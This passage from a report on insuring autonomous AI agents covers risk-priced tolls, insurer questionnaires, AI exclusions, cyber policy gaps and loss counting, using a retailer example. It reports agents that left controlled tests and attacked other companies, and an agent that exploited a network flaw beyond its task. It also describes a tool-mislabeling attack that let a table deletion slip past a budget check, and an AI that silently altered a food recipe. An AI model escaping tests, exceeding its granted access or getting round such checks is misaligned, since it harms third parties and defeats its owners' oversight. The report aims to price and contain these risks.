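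The proof also requires that the interface can read the running total and update it before pricing the next action. The risk must depend on that total and on outside circumstances, not on the order of the actions. Opening a new session, renaming an action or using another agent must not reset the total. The proof applies only within one underwriting boundary, which is the unit over which the contract adds up exposure, such as one company's refunds over a certain period.

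*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a follow-up from June, deals with companies that spread payments across several boundaries. In its example, each boundary has a free allowance of $100 and charges 50% of anything above that. A company that pays $1,000 in ten separate sessions of $100 would owe nothing. If the contract adds together everything under the same company's control and charges 50% of the total, the company owes $500 however it divides the money. This works only if the insurer can find out which sessions, agents and related businesses belong to the same company.

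The choice of boundary can greatly change the price. In the coupon test, Chen counted each customer separately. If the retailer did the same with a $100 allowance and refunded $60 to each of 2,000 customers, it would need no reserve. Under the 50% charge in the June example, the same $120,000 in refunds would cost the retailer $60,000 a month, even though it owes most of those refunds anyway. The example is only illustrative, but a real contract would need something between these extremes.

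Separate boundaries for each customer would also miss a fraud in which many people tell the same story, so the retailer would still need the daily and monthly limits on refunds. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) also recommends limiting the total and monitoring the combined total of all a company's agents that use the same underlying model.

### Other ways to avoid the toll

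A company could also save money by using an unreliable model. If a model's commands are too badly formed for the interface to read, nothing happens, and a carelessly written contract might count this as a safe result. In the larger of two tests that Chen cites, about 36% of the commands from the model Kimi-K2.5 were invalid.

Chen works out what this could mean for a company that gains $1,350 from each successful action and loses $500 from each failure. If the company had to pay the average reserve in the database tests, $7,131, as a toll, a working model would cost it about $5,780 per action, while a model that always failed would cost only $500. Chen's remedy is to send unreadable commands to a person and charge a fee of about $5,280 or more for each. But no sensible company would use the agent at these prices, which suggests that the reserves are far too high to serve as charges.

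A company might also declare a reliable model and run a cheaper one. In Chen's example, this saves $200 in tolls and the insurer has a 30% chance of noticing. The penalty must be at least $667 for the expected penalty to cover the saving. No penalty is large enough if the insurer has no chance of noticing.

### Assumed losses and labels

The prices depend on loss values that nobody has checked against real losses. Chen assumed a loss of $1,350 for deleting the table in the live test, yet the reserve for it was almost five times as high. Extra caution makes the guarantee safer, but the company then has to set aside more money or give up useful actions.

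The interface must also label every tool correctly. In one test, Chen gave the agent a general tool for sending commands to a database. A simple version of the interface treated the command to delete a table as an external commitment. It reserved 230 instead of the 1,000 required for the correct class, so the deletion went through on a budget of 500. A fixed list that assigns such commands to the right class stopped the attack, but it covers only the commands in the test. A company would have to extend the list for each new tool, and an attacker needs to find only one omission. The interface also offers no protection if someone steals the credentials for the payment system and bypasses the interface.

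Chen's guarantee covers only how much risk the company spends through the interface. Chen does not claim that tolls make an agent behave better. An agent with no cheaper alternative may stop working, and one that avoids a priced action may do more harm elsewhere.

The prices are not based on insured claims, and Chen lists a trial with a working business as future research. Xu and colleagues also had no settled claims, but they estimated the size of losses from public cases and compared their types of loss with 10,037 recorded incidents. A retailer could get a better estimate for refunds from its own records. If one refund in a hundred was wrong, and each wrong refund lost $60 on average, the interface could start from a loss of 60 cents per refund. There would be much less data for public replies, because most retailers have probably never faced a defamation claim over one.

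## What insurers ask, cover and exclude in 2026

Insurers have begun to ask companies about AI, but few of the questions they have published concern what an agent is allowed to spend, decide or publish. The wording of existing policies can matter more than a company's answers, because a policy written to cover losses from hackers or careless employees may not cover a loss that an agent causes while using its normal permissions.

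### What insurers and brokers ask

The insurer Chubb's July 2026 checklist, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, lists 16 questions for companies to ask their insurance brokers. They include which policy would pay if an AI system's output cost a customer money, and whether an exclusion for automated decisions applies when AI was only part of the cause. None is about an agent's spending limit, human approval of its actions or its messages to outsiders. The closest is about which controls insurers expect and whether these will become binding.

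In April, Chubb published a longer guide with the same title, which gives examples of such controls, such as calling back to confirm a request, requiring two people to approve it, and confirming it through a separate channel. Chubb is concerned with fraudsters who imitate an executive's voice, but a rule that two people must approve every payment would also stop an agent from paying by itself. The guide advises companies to ask whether the controls will be warranties, meaning promises that a customer must keep to stay covered. A warranty of dual approval would be a problem for the retailer, whose service agent pays 2,000 refunds a month without any approval. In its version for brokers, Chubb also asks whether the expected controls are implicit conditions of cover. If they are, the retailer might discover them only after a claim.

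The February 2026 report *Ready or Not* focuses more on what AI systems do. Lockton Re, the reinsurance business of the insurance broker Lockton, wrote it with Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance. In one example, a customer-service chatbot promises customers the wrong warranty terms, although nobody has hacked it (Lockton Re, 2026). The loss comes from a commitment the chatbot made, as it did at Air Canada. According to Carrier Management (2026), the report describes insurers assessing each model by factors such as the industry, the context of its outputs, the underlying model, the version and the use. A description of the use would probably show that a chatbot talks to customers, but not how much it may promise them. Armilla has a commercial interest in the report's suggestion that AI should be its own class of risk.

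Application forms can be much narrower. Philadelphia Indemnity, a US insurer, asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software or services, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The retailer would answer zero, despite its agent's $1.44 million in yearly refunds, because it sells ordinary goods and only uses AI. The question suits a software company, whose mistakes could reach all its customers.

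An article on Mondaq, a website that carries commentary by law firms, recommends better questions. Insurers would ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, what stops agents from reaching systems outside their scope, what the company forbids agents to do, and how it finds AI tools that employees use without permission. The retailer could answer most of these questions from its authorisation matrix, but it could answer them all completely without mentioning the $200 refund limit. We know of no insurer that asks for an agent's commitment limit on its application form, though many forms are not public.

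### Whether the answers change the price

An insurer may ask a question without using the answer to set the premium. The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) reports that some insurers change their prices, policy limits and sublimits (lower limits for particular kinds of loss) in response to answers about AI controls. This is the most direct evidence that controls affect the terms companies get, but it comes from a law firm's account of a lunch discussion among companies' senior lawyers, which names no insurer and gives no figures. Some of the changes may reflect controls on data or employees' use of chatbots, so the account does not establish that lowering an agent's refund limit earns a discount.

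Newsmax reported in March 2026 that Founder Shield, an insurance brokerage, adds cover for AI malfunctions to professional services policies and can extend it, for an extra charge, to harm such as an AI system ordering too much stock. Newsmax did not say whether the charge depends on the largest order the agent may place, which would matter a great deal to a company whose purchasing agent can spend $50,000 at a time.

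Other accounts are predictions. In September, PYMNTS wrote that premiums may increasingly depend on permissions, human approval thresholds and monitoring. In November, Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could change how insurers underwrite and price as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). The warning is not evidence that insurers have already changed their prices.

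Lockton's reason for the warning is plausible, since the reviewers in the experiments described earlier approved many harmful actions. An insurer that discounted premiums for human approval alone would reward companies with careless reviewers as much as those with careful ones.

Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?*, an article about payments by AI agents, similarly argues that companies may need to redesign controls that rely on a person clicking "approve". An insurer could instead ask for the results of tests with planted errors. Those results would help it price the risk even if the company moved to automated checks, because the same tests would work on the software.

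### General liability exclusions

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add optional standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts forms that many US insurers use, wrote the exclusions. General liability insurance covers claims by outsiders for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all three if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

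The exclusions define generative AI roughly as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. They do not distinguish between agents that act and tools that only draft. If the retailer's agent falsely accused a customer of fraud in a public reply, either the broad or the narrower exclusion would probably remove cover for the customer's claim. The same could well be true if an employee published an accusation that an AI tool had drafted, because generative AI would still have contributed to it.

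The two exclusions differ if someone is hurt. In an earlier example, the agent tells parents that a car seat is safe for newborns. If this is wrong and a baby is injured, the narrower exclusion would leave bodily injury cover in place, while the broad one would probably remove it.

The definition could also miss software with more authority than the retailer's drafting aid. A conventional fraud model might close accounts automatically but output only a score, which may not count as creating content. An exclusion could therefore apply to the drafting aid but not to the fraud model. Carrier Management also reports that the definition of AI is a key factor in how these clauses work.

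Jonathan Mitchell of Founder Shield told Newsmax that some standard policies now have "absolute AI exclusion" clauses. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the law firm Stewarts advises companies to be careful about broad wording about what caused a loss. For example, if an AI agent plans a delivery route and the driver injures a pedestrian while speeding, the main cause is the speeding, but an insurer might refuse to pay under an exclusion for any loss in which AI played a part.

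Blanket exclusions are practical for insurers because excluding every AI system takes less work than finding out what each one is allowed to do. General liability insurers do not yet model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to Carrier Management's summary of the Lockton Re report. But an exclusion could instead depend on a system's authority, for example by applying only to statements that nobody approved before publication. The drafting aid would then still be covered, provided the employee actually read the drafts.

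### Which policy would pay for the agent's mistakes

A policy without an AI exclusion may still not cover an agent's mistake. Chubb lists common AI incidents in its April guide, with the policies most likely to cover them, but stresses that the outcome depends on each policy's wording. This table applies four of Chubb's cases to the retailer.

| Incident at the retailer | Policy most likely to respond | Main difficulty |
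|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a refund to the wrong person | Crime, or errors and omissions | Many crime policies do not cover pure error |
| The agent's wrong advice costs a customer money | Errors and omissions | The customer may have to prove that she relied on the advice |
| The agent defames a customer in a reply | Media liability | The policy may exclude this kind of content |
| An attacker tricks the agent into revealing orders | Cyber | The policy has to cover malicious acts and privacy claims |

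Errors and omissions insurance covers claims from people who lose money because of a company's professional mistakes. When the agent pays a refund to the wrong person, however, the retailer itself loses the money, and there may be no claim from anyone else. If the retailer's crime policy requires fraud, it might not cover an honest mistake by the agent. Paying refunds, the agent's most frequent action, could therefore be the hardest one for the retailer to insure.

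Some insurers have added clauses on AI errors to technology policies. According to Carrier Management, these clauses may be too narrow and serve companies that develop AI products rather than companies that use them. The retailer would probably have to find cover elsewhere.

Insurers may not treat an AI agent as an employee, even if a company lists it alongside staff in its authorisation matrix. A commercial property company tried to insure an agent as a member of staff and ended up with a special policy, Phil Dawson of Armilla told Newsmax. Many employment practices policies, which cover claims such as discrimination in hiring, refer to "natural persons", meaning human beings.

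### Why a cyber policy might not respond

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI agents had left controlled tests and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies in response, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Reuters noted that the incidents had caused no reported damage. They are therefore more useful for testing what the policies mean than for estimating the cost of future claims.

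The victim of such an attack is in a fairly good position. Stewarts explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access to the victim's systems, whether by a person or a machine. They may pay for incident response, data restoration and business interruption.

The company that runs the agent may have less protection. Its cyber policy does not automatically cover damage to others. Some policies cover "system failure", but the definition may not include an agent acting outside its owner's systems. An errors and omissions policy usually applies only if someone alleges a wrongful act, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent.

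Policies also commonly exclude intentional harm. An agent might appear to attack deliberately when nobody at the company wanted it to. Stewarts argues that companies should start from the position that intent is a state of the human mind, so the agent's conduct is not the company's intentional wrongdoing. An insurer would still want to examine what people told the agent to do and how they supervised it.

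Cyber insurance may not cover a loss that an agent causes through access its owner deliberately gave it. Most cyber policies require a particular security event, such as an employee's unauthorised access to data or an attack on a server. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits a flaw on its own, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no conventional hacker, and the agent had permission to enter the network.

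The same thing could happen to the retailer without an attack. Suppose the agent misreads a new fraud rule and closes 5,000 accounts in a weekend. At $400 in yearly purchases per account, up to $2 million in sales would be at stake. Nobody would have gained unauthorised access, because the agent used its own credentials and a permission the retailer gave it.

Broad authority can therefore increase the damage that an agent can do while leaving fewer of its actions unauthorised. A narrow written scope might help the retailer's claim, because closing accounts beyond an hourly limit looks more like unauthorised access than closing them under an unlimited permission. This argument might still fail if the policy requires an outside attacker. The law on access is also unsettled. The Legal 500 cites *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent, as an example of uncertainty over whether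 the user or the agent is "accessing" a system. A US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction in that case in August 2026.

So far, most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording rather than excluding AI, according to Reuters. QBE's cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures that affect many customers at once. Others may decide that a costly decision by an agent that works as designed is not a cyber event. That would probably leave the 5,000 closed accounts outside the cyber policy.

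### One loss or many

An agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times, so the way a policy counts losses may decide how much the insurer pays. Stewarts points out that thousands of agent actions might count as one event, several attacks, or a series with a single cause. The count affects both the policy limit and the number of deductibles, the amounts the customer pays before the insurer pays anything.

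In an invented example, the retailer's agent pays 1,500 false claims of $200 during a three-day fraud, for a total of $300,000. The policy covers the fraud, with a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $250,000 for each event. It has no limit on the yearly total.

| How the policy counts the fraud | Calculation | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| One event | $300,000 − $10,000 = $290,000, above the limit | $250,000 |
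| Three events, one a day | 3 × ($100,000 − $10,000) | $270,000 |
| 1,500 events, one per refund | Each $200 loss is below the deductible | Nothing |

The retailer's $200 limit reduces its exposure, but under the last method of counting it also keeps each individual loss below the deductible. A company whose agent makes many small payments should therefore ask for wording that combines related payments into one event.

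### A policy for AI errors

Armilla offers affirmative cover, which pays for AI errors even without a security event. It is a Lloyd's coverholder, a business that can issue insurance on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re back its products, according to Araullo (2026), in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*.

The product combines errors and omissions insurance with a performance guarantee. Michael Giuliano of the risk consultancy McGill and Partners told GARP, an association of risk managers, that the guarantee pays if a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss". The guarantee could cover the chatbot that promised the wrong warranty terms, since it can pay even when nobody has hacked the chatbot.

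Cover depends on what "parameters" means. If it means the agent's permissions, a $300 refund by the retailer's agent would be outside them, but a wrong refund of $60 would be inside. Most of the agent's everyday mistakes would then have no cover.

If the parameters include an error rate, the guarantee could cover ordinary mistakes. Carrier Management describes an approach in which the insurer assesses a target for the model's performance before offering cover. Suppose the target is one wrong refund in a hundred, and the actual rate rises to one in twenty. Over a year of 24,000 refunds, the agent would make 1,200 mistakes instead of 240. At $60 each, the extra 960 would cost $57,600. The retailer would need records good enough to prove that the rate had changed.

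Before covering a model, Armilla tests it for vulnerabilities and checks whether the customer's risk management meets international standards, according to Newsmax. It avoids mental health applications and anything related to medical diagnosis. Eligibility therefore depends on what a system is for as well as how well it works. A mental health chatbot might have no power to spend money and still be too risky for Armilla because of what it could tell someone.

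The policy limit caps what the insurer pays, so the company bears any loss above it. If the limit were $1 million, a loss of $1.5 million would leave the retailer with $500,000 to pay. One supporter of the product told GARP that it sets "a quantifiable ceiling on potential losses", but this is true only up to the policy limit.

### How insurers use AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company planned from the start to connect its AIUC-1 standard to insurance. Fortune (2025) described the company's three services as a standard, independent audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe a system is. The policies could cover, for example, losses from a sales agent that accidentally exposes customers' personal information.

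ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, later obtained both the certificate and a policy. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. The company says the results enabled "leading insurers", which Coverager does not name, to cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving a customer incorrect information.

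Insurers therefore appear to use the certificate as evidence when they decide whether to offer cover. This does not show whether they charge less for an agent with a lower spending limit. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?* describes 51 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability, with controls that depend on each agent's capabilities. An agent that can send payments might need more controls than one that only answers questions, but a requirement to control payments does not set a maximum amount.

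ElevenLabs provides the technology, but its customers decide what their agents may do. A museum could use a voice agent to announce opening hours, while a bank could let one transfer money. Both agents might run on the same certified platform, but the bank could lose far more, so an insurer would need to see each customer's authorisation matrix as well as the platform's certification.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

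Critics could object that classifying agents by granted authority understates exposure whenever an agent does something its owner never allowed, and the incidents at AI developers support this objection. An authorisation matrix would list an agent in a closed test as having no authority over outside systems, so a premium based on granted authority would include nothing for the risk that it attacks another company.

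Insurers should rate an agent's access controls and monitoring along with its authority. The opinion article *Insurance's Key Role for AI Agents*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, argues that insurers can measure and price the remaining risk only once an agent's behaviour has firm bounds. Its example is a restricted digital token, which limits an agent's spending through the payment system. AP2's signed mandates work similarly.

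Monitoring matters even when an agent stays within its limits. The Edinburgh Futures Institute notes that AI can fail while doing exactly what its designers intended, and calls for continuous oversight instead of one-off tests. Stephen Turner of the law firm DAC Beachcroft warns of AI systems that detect and repair faults without anyone noticing. In his example, a system in a food factory changes the ratio of ingredients and makes the product hazardous. If the system had permission to adjust the recipe, an insurer that checked only for forbidden actions would miss the mistake.

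The next table compares four versions of the retailer, all with the same written limit of $200 per refund. In each version, the agent makes 100 wrong refunds a day, each for the largest amount the payment system accepts, until staff notice at their next check.

| Largest refund the system accepts | Daily total the system enforces | Time until staff check | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10,000 | 1 day | $10,000 |
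| $200 | None | 1 day | $20,000 |
| $200 | None | 7 days | $140,000 |
| $500 | None | 7 days | $350,000 |

The largest loss is 35 times the smallest, although all four retailers grant the same authority. An insurer that knew only the written limit would treat them alike. To tell them apart, it would need the results of tests like those described earlier and a record of how quickly staff notice wrong refunds.
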